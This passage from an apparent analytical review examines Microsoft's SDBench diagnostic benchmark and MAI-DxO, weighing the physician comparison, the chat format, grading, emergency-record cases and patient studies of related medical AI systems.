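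Answers from the same physician are related too. If all the physicians had done the same number of cases, replacing the best one with an average one would lower the group's score by about one point.

Statisticians adjust for overlap of this kind by calculating an effective sample size. For answers grouped by case, the formula is:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers per case, and ρ measures how similar the answers to one case are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different cases) to 1 (all right or all wrong). The preprint doesn't report ρ, so the table uses three assumed values.

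| ρ | Effective sample | 95% interval for the physicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 764 | 17% to 23% |
| 0.3 | 160 | 14% to 26% |
| 1 | 56 | 9% to 30% |

Differences between physicians would widen these intervals a little more. But chance can't explain the gap between the physicians and MAI-DxO. Even the widest of these intervals ends at about 30%, while MAI-DxO's interval on the same 56 cases starts at about 74%.

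Carvalho and colleagues make a stronger argument about who the 21 physicians were. A larger sample of the same kind of doctor would give a more precise average for generalists working alone and from memory, but it would not measure how well specialists perform, or generalists who can ask for help.

### Generalists on specialist cases

NEJM cases often take several specialists to solve, and neither version of the study included specialists. This objection appeared quickly in reports on the *Science* version. Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and 박 attributes the same objection to the American technology site TechCrunch.

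Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases cover so many fields. A heart specialist would have an advantage on the heart cases and perhaps none on the others. They also write that nobody should expect a single doctor to master the whole range.

This is a reasonable defence of the choice, but it leaves out referral, the main thing a generalist does with a case like this. Nori and colleagues themselves give the example of an undiagnosed cancer, where the primary care doctor forms some first ideas and refers the patient to an oncologist, who arranges the advanced tests. SDBench has no way to refer a patient. The woman in Case 18-2025 had thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta. A family doctor who recognized that this was serious and sent her to the right hospital department that day would have done the job well, but would get no credit in SDBench without naming Erdheim-Chester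 disease.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the cases are spread evenly over ten fields, and a specialist solves 70% of cases in their own field and 20% in the other nine. Working alone on all the cases, the specialist would score 25%, hardly better than a generalist. Now suppose a generalist sees each patient first and refers them to the right specialist 80% of the time. Together they would score 60% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%). Replacing the generalists with specialists might therefore change the results very little, while allowing referrals could change them a lot.

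Habits that serve generalists well at work may also have put them at a disadvantage. Medical students learn to think of horses, not zebras, when they hear hoofbeats, meaning that common diseases are more likely than rare ones. The Stack asks whether MAI-DxO is good at finding rare diseases but not at recognising common ones. SDBench contains many rare diseases and, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, no healthy patients, so it can't measure how often an agent finds a disease that isn't there. A doctor who was slow to suspect rare diseases would lose points in almost every case and never gain any for avoiding a false alarm.

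The physicians also had little chance to adjust. The developers could see what MAI-DxO got wrong on the 248 older NEJM cases and refine it, but the physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right. They therefore couldn't discover that they were considering diseases that were too common, or that their answers were too vague for the Judge.

### Typing to a Gatekeeper

Doctors normally meet their patients and can see that someone is short of breath or has swollen legs before asking anything. In the chat, a physician learns this only from the opening text or by requesting it. Antipov points out that MAI-DxO didn't have to examine a living person, interpret scans or cope with a patient's incomplete answers.

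On balance, the format probably favoured the AI systems. The Gatekeeper's clear answers and written scan results spared the physicians some difficulties too, but language models are best at extracting information from text, and the physicians had no chance to examine a patient, which only they could have done.

The way MAI-DxO asks questions supports this. In Case 18-2025 it asked 15 questions, many of which combined several questions in one. One covered eight kinds of symptom, including chest pain, night sweats and changes in bowel habits. Writing such long questions takes a language model almost no effort. Physicians asked fewer than seven questions per case, and someone typing for hours is likely to keep them short.

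Nori and colleagues also limited physicians to one request at a time, to make the chat interface easier to use. MAI-DxO could group its questions and tests. In the check on the 56 held-out cases described earlier, it scored 83.9% either way and spent 21% less when it made one request at a time. An agent that sees each result before ordering the next test can skip tests that have become unnecessary. So the restriction shouldn't have made the physicians less accurate, and it may have lowered their costs.

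The comparison is good evidence about MAI-DxO but weaker evidence about physicians. A language model doesn't tire from sending separate messages, but a physician who would normally tick six boxes on a laboratory form might order only three of those tests if each one required another message.

In the preprint's closest comparison, MAI-DxO and the physicians worked on the same 56 cases, making one request at a time and using no references. MAI-DxO solved 83.9% at $3,991 per case, and the physicians solved 19.9% at $2,963. MAI-DxO was 4.2 times as accurate and cost about a third more.

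### Time and motivation

The physicians had no time limit, but they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and made almost 14 requests. That is about 51 seconds per request, including the time to read the reply, think and type. Doctors at a hospital might discuss such a patient for days.

The instructions asked physicians to finish as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to give up on hard ones. They spent an average of about seven hours on the study, with no feedback and no real patients at risk, so they probably didn't all try as hard as they do at work.

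More effort would probably have helped the physicians, since those who ordered more tests were generally more accurate, but it seems very unlikely to have closed the gap. An unaided physician who doesn't know that a disease exists won't think of it after another hour. Physicians with references could search for unfamiliar combinations of symptoms, but they still missed almost two thirds of the cases in the *Science* version.

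A small experiment could measure the effect of effort. One group of physicians would get five cases each, a whole day to work on them, and a payment for every correct diagnosis. Another group would get the original instructions. If the first group scored 45% and the second 36%, poor motivation would explain nine points of the gap.

### One doctor or a hospital team

Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare AI systems with individual physicians or with teams of generalists and specialists, like those in a hospital, but they leave the question open. They argue that a language model combines a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. This would explain why it outperforms any one doctor on cases like these, but it would also make comparison with a single doctor a rather easy test.

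The right comparison depends on what the AI system would replace or assist. In a rural clinic where the nearest specialist is hours away, the realistic alternative is one generalist with a textbook and an internet connection, so the 36.1% is the relevant score. Nori and colleagues write that their results point to possible gains in remote and poorly resourced settings. Dominic King made a similar case to TechCrunch, Сизов reports, calling the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply the biggest problem in health care. For a patient already in a large teaching hospital, the alternative is a team, and neither version of the study measured how well a team would do.

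SDBench can't measure the accuracy of teams of doctors from the published cases alone. The answer key is the diagnosis that the hospital's own doctors reached, so they were right every time by definition. That perfect score isn't a fair measure of teams, because the journal has little reason to publish cases that nobody solved. The hospital's doctors also had real patients and far more than 12 minutes per case.

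A team of physicians could come much closer to MAI-DxO than one physician. Suppose three physicians with references each have a 36.1% chance of solving a case, their errors are unrelated, and the group always recognizes the right answer when one of them suggests it. The group would solve 74% of cases (1 − 0.639³), and a group of five would solve 89%, which is more than MAI-DxO. Real groups of generalists would do worse, because they tend to miss the same rare diseases and sometimes talk each other out of the right answer. A group that included the right specialist might do better.

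The researchers could learn something about how a team of physicians would perform without recruiting anyone else. With about 14 answers to each of the 56 cases, they could count how many cases at least one physician solved, and in how many the most common answer was correct. The preprint plots the physicians' scores case by case but doesn't report either total. If 80% of the cases had at least one correct answer, the group already had most of the knowledge it needed, and better collaboration might have brought it out. If only 40% did, a team of generalists would have needed specialists or an AI system to do much better.

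A direct test would let several doctors share one chat with the Gatekeeper and refer the patient to a specialist for a fee. The doctors could then consult real colleagues, as MAI-DxO consults simulated ones.

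## The same kind of case shown all at once

Before SDBench, researchers usually tested language models on CPC cases by showing them the whole published case presentation and asking for a ranked list of diagnoses. Tested this way, OpenAI's o3 put the correct disease first in 60% of cases. On SDBench, where it started with two or three sentences about each case, it solved 78.6%.

### Three studies of the case presentation

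Three studies gave a model only the opening part of each CPC article, which is roughly the evidence the expert discussant had.

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested AMIE, a version of Google's PaLM 2 model with extra medical training. AMIE read each patient's history, typically about 1,000 words, and listed ten diagnoses. A specialist in the relevant field then graded the list.

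Twenty American internists worked on the same 302 cases. Unlike AMIE, they could also see the admission scans and laboratory tables. They listed possible diagnoses from memory, then revised the list. For each case, one physician revised with search engines and other references, and another could use AMIE as well. The correct disease appeared on more of the lists revised with AMIE (51.8% against 44.5%), but it came first about as often (25.2% against 24.3%). AMIE alone did better than the physicians who used it, partly because they tended to stick to their original ideas.

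In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, on 143 cases. Eric Horvitz, last author on the SDBench study, also co-wrote this one. Two physicians graded each list of possible diagnoses from 0 to 5, giving a 5 only to lists that contained the exact diagnosis. On 101 cases that McDuff's physicians had also attempted, o1-preview outperformed them on first choices and on whole lists.

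*Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called CPC-Bench. Its main diagnostic task uses 377 cases and is graded by another language model, GPT-4.1. The physician scores come from McDuff's study, so the model and the physicians did not work on exactly the same cases.

| | McDuff and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues | Buckley and colleagues | SDBench preprint |
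|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 302, from 2013–2023 | 143, from 2021–2024 | 377, from 2015–2025 | 304, from 2017–2025 |
| Model | AMIE | o1-preview | o3 | o3, plain prompt |
| Information at the start | Patient's history | Case presentation | Case presentation | Two or three sentences |
| Withheld | Scans, laboratory tables, later tests, discussion, diagnosis | Later tests, discussion, diagnosis | Images, later tests, discussion, diagnosis | Everything else, until requested |
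| Grader | One specialist per case | Two physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
| Correct disease first | 29.2% | 52% | 60% | 78.6% (only one answer allowed) |
| Correct disease in the list | 59.1% | 78.3% | 84% | No list |
| Physicians' first answers | 15.9% unaided, 24.3% with references | Below o1-preview on 101 shared cases | 24% with references, from McDuff's study | 19.9% unaided |

Unaided internists who could read the whole presentation were right 15.9% of the time, slightly less often than the unaided generalists who had to type questions to SDBench's Gatekeeper. The chat format therefore probably isn't the main reason doctors scored low on SDBench.

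The lead over physicians is also similar in both formats. When the case presentation was shown all at once, o3 was right 3.8 times as often as unaided physicians, compared with 3.9 times on SDBench. Compared with physicians who could use references, o3 was right 2.5 times as often on CPC-Bench, and plain GPT-5 was right 2.2 times as often in the *Science* version of SDBench. The physicians, cases and graders all differed, so the ratios are this close partly by luck, but the models' large lead doesn't depend on the sequential format.

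### Why o3 scored higher with less to start from

The comparable figures for o3 are 60% and 78.6%. The 84% figure counts a case as correct if any of ten diagnoses is right, whereas SDBench accepts only one diagnosis and penalizes hedging.

The case presentations in the earlier CPC studies stop before the decisive test, and a model reading one can't order that test, although it could on SDBench. Nori and colleagues nevertheless describe those studies as implicitly assuming "perfect information".

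In Case 18-2025, the correct disease reached the top of MAI-DxO's list only after the first round of tests. If MAI-DxO had been given a fixed presentation that ended before those tests, its first choice would have been wrong, but its list would still have counted as a success because it included the correct disease.

On CPC-Bench, o3 listed the correct disease, but not first, in about 24% of cases. If further tests had moved it to the top in about three quarters of those, o3 would have scored about 78%, the same as on SDBench. This is plausible because o3 chose an appropriate test in 98% of cases when Buckley and colleagues asked models what to order next.

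Synthetic findings could have the same effect because they may be clearer than real ones. The preprint's scores combine cases solved with real findings and cases solved with synthetic ones, so they can't show how much of the 18.6-point difference comes from each.

Grading also affects the scores. SDBench accepts answers that miss a minor detail. In CPC-Bench, GPT-4.1 checks whether the correct diagnosis appears in the list, and its results matched physicians' on 86% of 1,467 lists. Small changes in what counts as correct can move scores a lot. When Brodeur and colleagues counted very close and potentially helpful diagnoses as well as exact ones, o1-preview's score rose from 78.3% to 97.9%. Many of those looser answers would be wrong under SDBench's rules, so its grading probably explains less than 20 points of the difference, but it could still explain several.

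The choice of cases is unlikely to explain much of the difference in scores. Buckley and colleagues left out 32 of 409 recent cases because the articles had no section on differential diagnosis, while SDBench kept every case in its period. Even if 8% of SDBench's cases lacked that section and o3 solved all of them, a score of 60% on the rest would give it only about 63% overall.

Memory of the articles is also a weak explanation, because o3 could have used it in both tests, and a long presentation should be easier to recognize than a short opening text. Buckley and colleagues found little sign that o3 recognized cases early. They revealed the presentation in stages, and after the first event in the patient's history, o3 had the correct disease in its top ten only 27% of the time. By the fifth event, that had risen 29 points. In the preprint of the o1-preview study, *Superhuman performance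 of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared cases from before and after o1-preview's training data ended in October 2023. The model scored 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones. The difference could easily be chance, since the percentages imply only 34 newer cases.

### The same cases in both formats

Two studies have tested models on the same cases with the evidence shown all at once and with the model having to ask for it. Every model did worse when it had to ask. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 NEJM case reports into simulated consultations. The model starts with one sentence and has up to 50 turns to order tests and question a simulated patient, who answers in everyday language. If the model orders a test that the article doesn't report, it is told that the result is unavailable.

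In the all-at-once version, the model receives the patient's full story and every test result in the article, including biopsies. This is far more information than the presentation o3 read for CPC-Bench. The table shows four of the seven models. For the last column, Ravenda and colleagues gave the other models the questions, answers and test results from the consultations of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, and asked them for a diagnosis.

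| Model | All at once | Own consultation | Loss in points | GLM's consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |

Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled when a better interviewer collected the evidence, recovering about 70% of the drop from its all-at-once score. Scout's ability to interpret the answers hadn't changed, so its main weakness was choosing questions and tests. But even GLM, the best interviewer, missed a lot of useful evidence, because GPT-6 Luna still scored more than 27 points lower with GLM's consultations than when it saw the cases all at once.

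Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with published case reports from PubMed, a public database of medical articles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the correct disease first in 69% of cases when it was given full information and in 35% when it had to ask for it. Across the six models, accuracy was between 26 and 44 percentage points lower when they had to ask.

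These results show that having to ask for evidence doesn't make a case easier, and that it makes the case much harder when the all-at-once version already contains the decisive test. So o3's higher score on SDBench must come from another difference between the two tests. Access to the decisive test is the most likely main reason, but neither study used SDBench's Gatekeeper or Judge, so neither can separate the effect of that access from the effects of synthetic findings or more generous grading.

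The best model in Hx2Dx reached only 54.4% in its consultations, while plain o3 reached 78.6% on SDBench. The grading in Hx2Dx is, if anything, more generous, because Ravenda and colleagues count a diagnosis as correct if it has the right disease category but isn't specific enough. Without those answers, GLM would have scored 36.6%. They didn't test the largest reasoning models, which may account for much of the difference.

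The two simulations also treat evidence differently. Hx2Dx returns scans as images, while SDBench's Gatekeeper describes them in words. This could matter a great deal because these models are weak at reading scans. When Buckley and colleagues gave o3 a radiology image and several possible diagnoses to choose from, with no other information about the patient, it was right 55% of the time. If the article omits a test, ordering it yields no result in Hx2Dx but produces a finding in SDBench.

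An experiment on the 304 SDBench cases could separate the explanations. Researchers would run o3 on the published presentation, on the presentation plus the decisive result, and on SDBench with and without synthetic findings, using the same Judge to grade every answer. The difference between the two presentation scores would show how much the decisive result helps, and the difference between the two SDBench scores would show how much the synthetic findings help. Regrading o3's existing first choices from CPC-Bench with SDBench's Judge would take less work and would show how much of the gap comes from grading.

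### What each format can measure

Showing everything at once is a good way to test reasoning from a given set of evidence. Every model gets the same text, so a wrong answer can't result from an unlucky question or an odd reply from a Gatekeeper. The ranked list also shows whether a model considered the right disease but placed it too low, which can't be seen from the single answer in SDBench.

When Buckley and colleagues removed normal findings, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, from the presentations, the share of correct first choices fell by four or five percentage points on average. An agent on SDBench gets most such findings only if it asks for them.

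But a model's skill at interpreting a complete case is a poor guide to its skill at investigating one. In the full results from Hx2Dx, GPT-6 Luna ranked first of seven models when it could read the whole case and third when it had to ask for information. A hospital that chose a model by its score on complete cases could pick the wrong one for taking histories or planning tests.

A sequential test can also show whether a model stops at the right time. In the study by Chiu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro requested investigations an average of only 2.3 times per case. Its average confidence in its final diagnoses was 77%, but its first choice was correct in 35% of cases. That looks like premature closure, although strict matching of disease codes may have understated its accuracy somewhat. Stopping later is not enough, since Ravenda and colleagues found that for most models, consultations that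 ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than successful ones.

In the all-at-once studies, the models also choose tests, but only once, and the tests have no prices. The two physicians in the o1-preview study judged the model's choice of next tests exactly right in 87.5% of 136 cases and unhelpful in 1.5%. In CPC-Bench, a plan gets full marks if it includes everything the patient's doctors did, no matter how much else it includes.

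This kind of scoring can miss the cost of unnecessary tests, as one plan from the o1-preview study shows. For a patient with low blood phosphate, the model suggested seven sets of laboratory tests, two kinds of PET scan, a whole-body MRI, a bone scan, genetic panels and possibly a bone biopsy. The patient's own doctors started with phosphate and creatinine levels, then measured the hormone FGF23, and ordered a PET scan only after that came back high. On SDBench, an agent that ordered the model's whole list at the start would have paid for all of it, including any scans that the first blood tests would have made unnecessary.

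## Cases from emergency department records

SDBench's 304 NEJM cases reveal little about how well an agent handles the colds, sore backs and simple infections that most doctors see far more often than rare diseases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the cases include no healthy patients, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent raises a false alarm.

### How a low disease rate produces false alarms

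Suppose an AI system checks 10,000 breathless patients for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. It finds 90% of the clots and wrongly diagnoses a clot in 5% of the patients who don't have one. These figures and the two groups of patients in the table are invented.

| | Half the patients have a clot | 1 in 100 has a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 5,000 | 100 |
| Clots found | 4,500 | 90 |
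| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Chance that a diagnosed clot is real | 95% | 15% |

The system performs equally well in both groups, but in the second its diagnoses of a clot are wrong more than five times as often as they are right. The 495 people wrongly diagnosed might get an unneeded scan, or blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

An agent developed on NEJM cases may be especially prone to false alarms, because its developers have little reason to discourage it from suspecting rare diseases.

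### The emergency set in the *Science* paper

According to IT之家, the *Science* paper's 325 emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency part of the MIMIC collection, and cover common reasons for an emergency visit. The records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these cases, 1.7 times the physicians' 46.8%. On the NEJM cases, it scored 2.3 times as high as physicians with references.

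The ratio fell mainly because the physicians scored 10.7 points higher than physicians with references had on the NEJM cases. MAI-DxO scored 2.9 points lower than it had on those cases, but this drop could be due to chance, since its 95% interval with 325 cases runs from about 76% to 85%.

Surprisingly, MAI-DxO still did no better on common illnesses than on some of the hardest cases in medicine. Part of the reason may be how the correct diagnoses were recorded. An NEJM article usually reports a biopsy or another decisive test, but an emergency record may contain only a doctor's best guess or a symptom such as "chest pain". Neither EconoTimes nor IT之家 explains how the researchers chose the 325 cases or settled the correct diagnoses. If 10% of the recorded diagnoses were impossible to reach from the evidence, MAI-DxO would have solved 89% of the remaining cases and the physicians 52%, leaving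 the ratio at 1.7.

The ratio depends more on what the physicians could consult. EconoTimes gives physicians' scores with and without references for the NEJM cases, but only one score for the emergency cases, and doesn't specify whether those physicians had references. On the NEJM cases, physicians with references scored 13.8 points higher. If the emergency physicians had none, and references would have helped them as much, they would have scored 60.6% with references, and the ratio would be 1.3. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a doctor has less need to look up a kidney infection than a disease they have never seen.

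There is also little evidence on costs. IT之家 reports Microsoft's statement that MAI-DxO costs a half or even a third as much as physicians, but doesn't specify which cases it refers to. On the NEJM cases, the two budgeted versions spent 47% and 28% as much as physicians with references, so the statement may just describe those results.

The emergency cases make it unlikely that MAI-DxO's lead depends on rare diseases, but they probably do less to address the objection about healthy patients. MIMIC-IV-ED contains vital signs, a few words about the main complaint and coded diagnoses, but not a full history. MIMIC's detailed histories are in discharge summaries, which doctors write for admitted patients. If Microsoft's researchers relied on those summaries, all 325 patients were ill enough to be admitted, whereas most people who visit an American emergency department go home.

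Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the false alarm rate, even in a set with many healthy patients, because it counts diagnosing a clot in a patient with a strained muscle the same as mistaking a clot for a strained muscle. A separate count of false alarms for a few dangerous diseases would be more useful to a hospital.

### Two other studies of hospital records

Two other 2026 studies compared AI systems with physicians on emergency cases. One, by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science*, also included the tests of o1-preview on CPC cases described earlier. For the other, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues built an agent called MIRA.

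| | SDBench emergency set | Brodeur and colleagues | Ferber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 325 | 76 | 311 |
| AI system | MAI-DxO | OpenAI's o1 | MIRA |
| Can order tests | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI accuracy | 80.3% | 67.1% at triage, 81.6% at admission | 87.8% |
| Physician accuracy | 46.8% | 50.0% and 55.3% at triage, 69.7% and 78.9% at admission | 71.1% and 78.1% |

#### Second opinions on 76 patients

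Brodeur and colleagues collected second opinions from o1 and two attending physicians (fully trained hospital doctors) on patients from Beth Israel's emergency department. The abstract reprinted by Medical Brief, a South African news site, describes the patients as randomly selected. That is a major advantage over the NEJM cases, which were chosen to be instructive.

The researchers graded the diagnoses at three points, from triage to hospital admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). They gave o1 the unedited text of the health records, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*. The model received no scans or other images and couldn't ask questions. The test is therefore closer to a case presented in three stages than to SDBench.

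Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the result as 67% against 55%, counting diagnoses that were correct or close. These are the triage scores for o1 and the better of the two physicians, a difference of nine patients. By the time of hospital admission, o1's lead over the same physician had shrunk to two patients, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information, perhaps because a few lines of notes fit many diseases and o1 is less likely than a physician to leave some out.

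The study also lacks healthy patients, even though it selected cases at random. The last of the three moments it examined was admission, so every patient was ill enough to stay in the hospital.

#### MIRA and its 574 cases

MIRA runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and works inside a simulation of the software hospitals use for records and orders. It exchanges messages with a simulated patient, a language model that answers from the history in a real patient's record. It can then request physical examination findings, choose from 246 laboratory tests, order scans, prescribe drugs and schedule operations. The results are the first recorded within 24 hours of the real patient's admission. An audit of all 933 conversations in the comparison with physicians found none in which the simulated patient revealed the diagnosis.

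The 574 cases come from MIMIC-IV, so these patients were also treated at Beth Israel. Each had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel), pancreatitis, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism or pancreatic cancer. MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of the cases correctly. It missed two of the 148 appendicitis cases, but was right in only 72.4% of pneumonia cases and 77.6% of urinary tract infections. Without appendicitis, its average would be about 85%, so the overall score depends partly on how many patients with each disease the researchers included.

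Ferber and colleagues selected cases in which the main discharge diagnosis matched the emergency department's diagnosis on admission, to leave out patients whose disease became apparent only later in their stay. The rule is sensible for a test that uses only the first day's results, but it also excludes the patients a second opinion could help most, those whom the emergency doctors misdiagnosed and the hospital later diagnosed correctly.

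Two physicians then reviewed 600 of the remaining cases and excluded 26 because the record lacked evidence essential to the diagnosis, such as a chest scan done at another hospital. The exclusions affected the eight diseases unequally, removing six of 35 pneumonia cases but only one of 149 appendicitis cases.

#### MIRA against two groups of physicians

Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA with two groups of physicians on 311 of the cases. One group was four board-certified physicians. The other was two board-certified physicians and four residents still training as specialists, a mix similar to the usual staff of a German emergency department. MIRA was correct in 30 more cases than the board-certified group and 52 more than the mixed group, and both differences were statistically significant.

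MIRA may have outperformed the board-certified physicians partly by being more thorough. It requested a physical examination in 97.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the physicians, and ordered 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with 28.3% for the physicians. The software had no ready-made panels, so ordering a full blood count meant selecting each measurement separately. As with SDBench's chat window, this probably put the physicians at a disadvantage. MIRA's extra orders were mostly for cheap blood tests, and the physicians ordered slightly more scans.

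The four board-certified physicians may have had an advantage of their own. They handled an average of about 78 cases each, enough to notice that the same few diseases kept recurring, whereas MIRA started each case afresh.

MAI-DxO led physicians by 33.5 percentage points, much more than MIRA's leads of 9.7 and 16.7. A stronger base model can't fully explain this, because MIRA scored higher than MAI-DxO. The larger difference is in the physicians' scores, 78.1% for Ferber's board-certified group and 46.8% for Microsoft's physicians. MIRA's cases were probably easier, since doctors can usually confirm any of the eight conditions within a day. Physicians make fewer mistakes on easier cases, so an AI system has less room to improve on their scores.

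#### A small test of false alarms

None of MIRA's 574 patients was healthy, but Ferber and colleagues ran a separate experiment that comes closer to measuring false alarms. They constructed 80 cases, half with pneumonia and half with pulmonary embolism, and had a modified version of MIRA decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. It admitted all 38 patients who needed to stay, but also nine of the 42 who didn't.

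In this experiment, where nearly half of the patients needed a bed, 9 of MIRA's 47 admissions (19%) were unnecessary. If only 10% had needed a bed and MIRA had made mistakes at the same rate, about two thirds of its admissions would have been unnecessary. Admitting too many people is usually safer than missing someone who is seriously ill, but in a crowded hospital it would soon use up the beds.

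All 80 patients had the disease in question, so the experiment measures how often MIRA overestimated the need for admission but not how often it would diagnose pneumonia in someone with a cold.

### Tests that nobody ordered

A hospital record contains results only for the tests that the patient's doctors ordered. For example, a patient might arrive breathless, and her doctors might see a shadow on her chest X-ray, diagnose pneumonia and admit her. If the shadow actually comes from a blood clot, and nobody orders the kind of CT scan that would show it, her record will still list pneumonia as the diagnosis.

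Suppose an AI agent suspects the clot and orders the scan. In MIRA's simulation, the result would be unavailable. According to the supplement to Kather (2026), this happens whenever an agent requests a test that the patient never had. In SDBench, the Gatekeeper invents results that fit the recorded case, so the scan would probably show pneumonia and no clot. Brodeur and colleagues didn't let o1 order anything, but it could still have named a clot as its diagnosis. If the answer key came from her record, that diagnosis would be marked wrong in all three studies, even though it was better than her doctors' diagnosis.

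The Gatekeeper's method is the most misleading here, because the invented scan would be evidence against the correct diagnosis. This should seldom happen in the NEJM cases, but some diagnoses in emergency records are guesses, and an invented result can make a doctor's wrong diagnosis look proven.

The patient in this example would also pass MIRA's selection rule, because her diagnosis was the same on admission and at discharge. The rule excludes cases where the hospital corrected a mistaken diagnosis, but keeps those where nobody noticed the mistake. Unnoticed mistakes are probably rare, since a board-certified physician checked the evidence for 90 randomly chosen cases and agreed with every diagnosis. However, like the hospital's doctors, that physician couldn't see the results of tests that nobody had ordered.

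A record is also an imperfect guide to which tests an agent should have ordered. Kather and colleagues note that some blood tests may be in the record only because they belong to a standard panel, and that a doctor may choose ultrasound over CT because of the equipment available. An agent that orders fewer tests than the record contains may therefore be skipping either useful tests or unnecessary ones.

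The written history can give an agent help that a real emergency doctor wouldn't have. MIRA's simulated patient bases its answers on the history in the discharge summary. Whoever wrote that summary usually knew the diagnosis by then and may have left out symptoms that turned out to be irrelevant. Ferber and colleagues accept that the answers may be more orderly than a real patient's. Brodeur and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using the record as it stood at each moment.

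All three sets of patients come from one Boston hospital, where Microsoft also plans its first hospital study. Credentialed researchers have been able to download MIMIC-IV for years, so some of it could have entered the models' training data. Ferber and colleagues think this is unlikely, but treat MIRA's scores as a possible upper bound. MAI-DxO's 80.3% may also be an upper bound for the same reason.

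Old records could still reveal some missed diagnoses. Patients sometimes return to the emergency department within days, and the second visit may show what doctors overlooked on the first. Researchers could give an agent only the record of the first visit and check whether it suggests the disease that doctors found on the second. They would also need records of patients who went home and stayed well, to count how often the agent wrongly suggests the same disease.

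## Studies with patients and practising doctors

Even if MAI-DxO solved every case in SDBench, it might not improve patients' health. That also depends on whether patients describe their symptoms clearly enough, whether doctors respond sensibly to its advice, and whether a better diagnosis changes the outcome of the illness. SDBench tests none of these, because the Gatekeeper's answers resemble a medical record and the simulation ends with the diagnosis.

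The losses at each step multiply. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an AI system could catch 100 diagnoses that doctors would otherwise miss. If 80 of the patients describe their symptoms clearly enough, doctors act on the advice for 60% of those 80, and the right treatment makes a lasting difference to a quarter of the remaining 48, then 12 people benefit.

Researchers have studied each of these steps, though with systems other than MAI-DxO.

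### Whether patients give usable answers

The study most similar to the one Microsoft plans took place at the same institution, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's AMIE with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at the hospital's primary care practice. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, a much newer model than the one in the CPC study described earlier.

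Patients typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before the appointment. AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses, and the patient's doctor received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it for safety reasons, but never had to.

Eight weeks later, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output worked out each final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had put the correct diagnosis first for 55 (56%) of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and in its top seven for 88 (90%). Other physicians, who didn't know which list was whose, found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors'. This result is impressive because the doctors could also examine the patient, read the record and see AMIE's transcript.

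So most of these patients could describe their symptoms well enough. But they were a favourable group, because they spoke English, had a computer, had a single main complaint and knew that a doctor was watching. Even so, two people had to drop out because the reason recorded for their visit wasn't what they wanted to discuss. The opening text in SDBench never misleads an agent in this way.

The 56% may also be slightly too high. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so it often depended on the judgement of a doctor who had been sent AMIE's list. If that doctor accepted a wrong suggestion, AMIE would have looked right.

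MAI-DxO's panel can diagnose only when its certainty passes a threshold. AMIE's confidence rose during the chats whether or not it was right, and if MAI-DxO's certainty is as uninformative with real patients, the threshold will be a poor guide to when to stop. The physicians also rated the doctors' plans for tests and treatment as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. This fits the high spending of plain models on SDBench, but it is weaker evidence about MAI-DxO, which spends less.

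### When the public leads the conversation

A trial at the University of Oxford had a much worse result. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any other source they liked.

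| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one. Some chatbot users left out important details, and some missed a correct suggestion. These failures didn't show up in the same way when the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, so a benchmark that uses a simulated patient may miss them.

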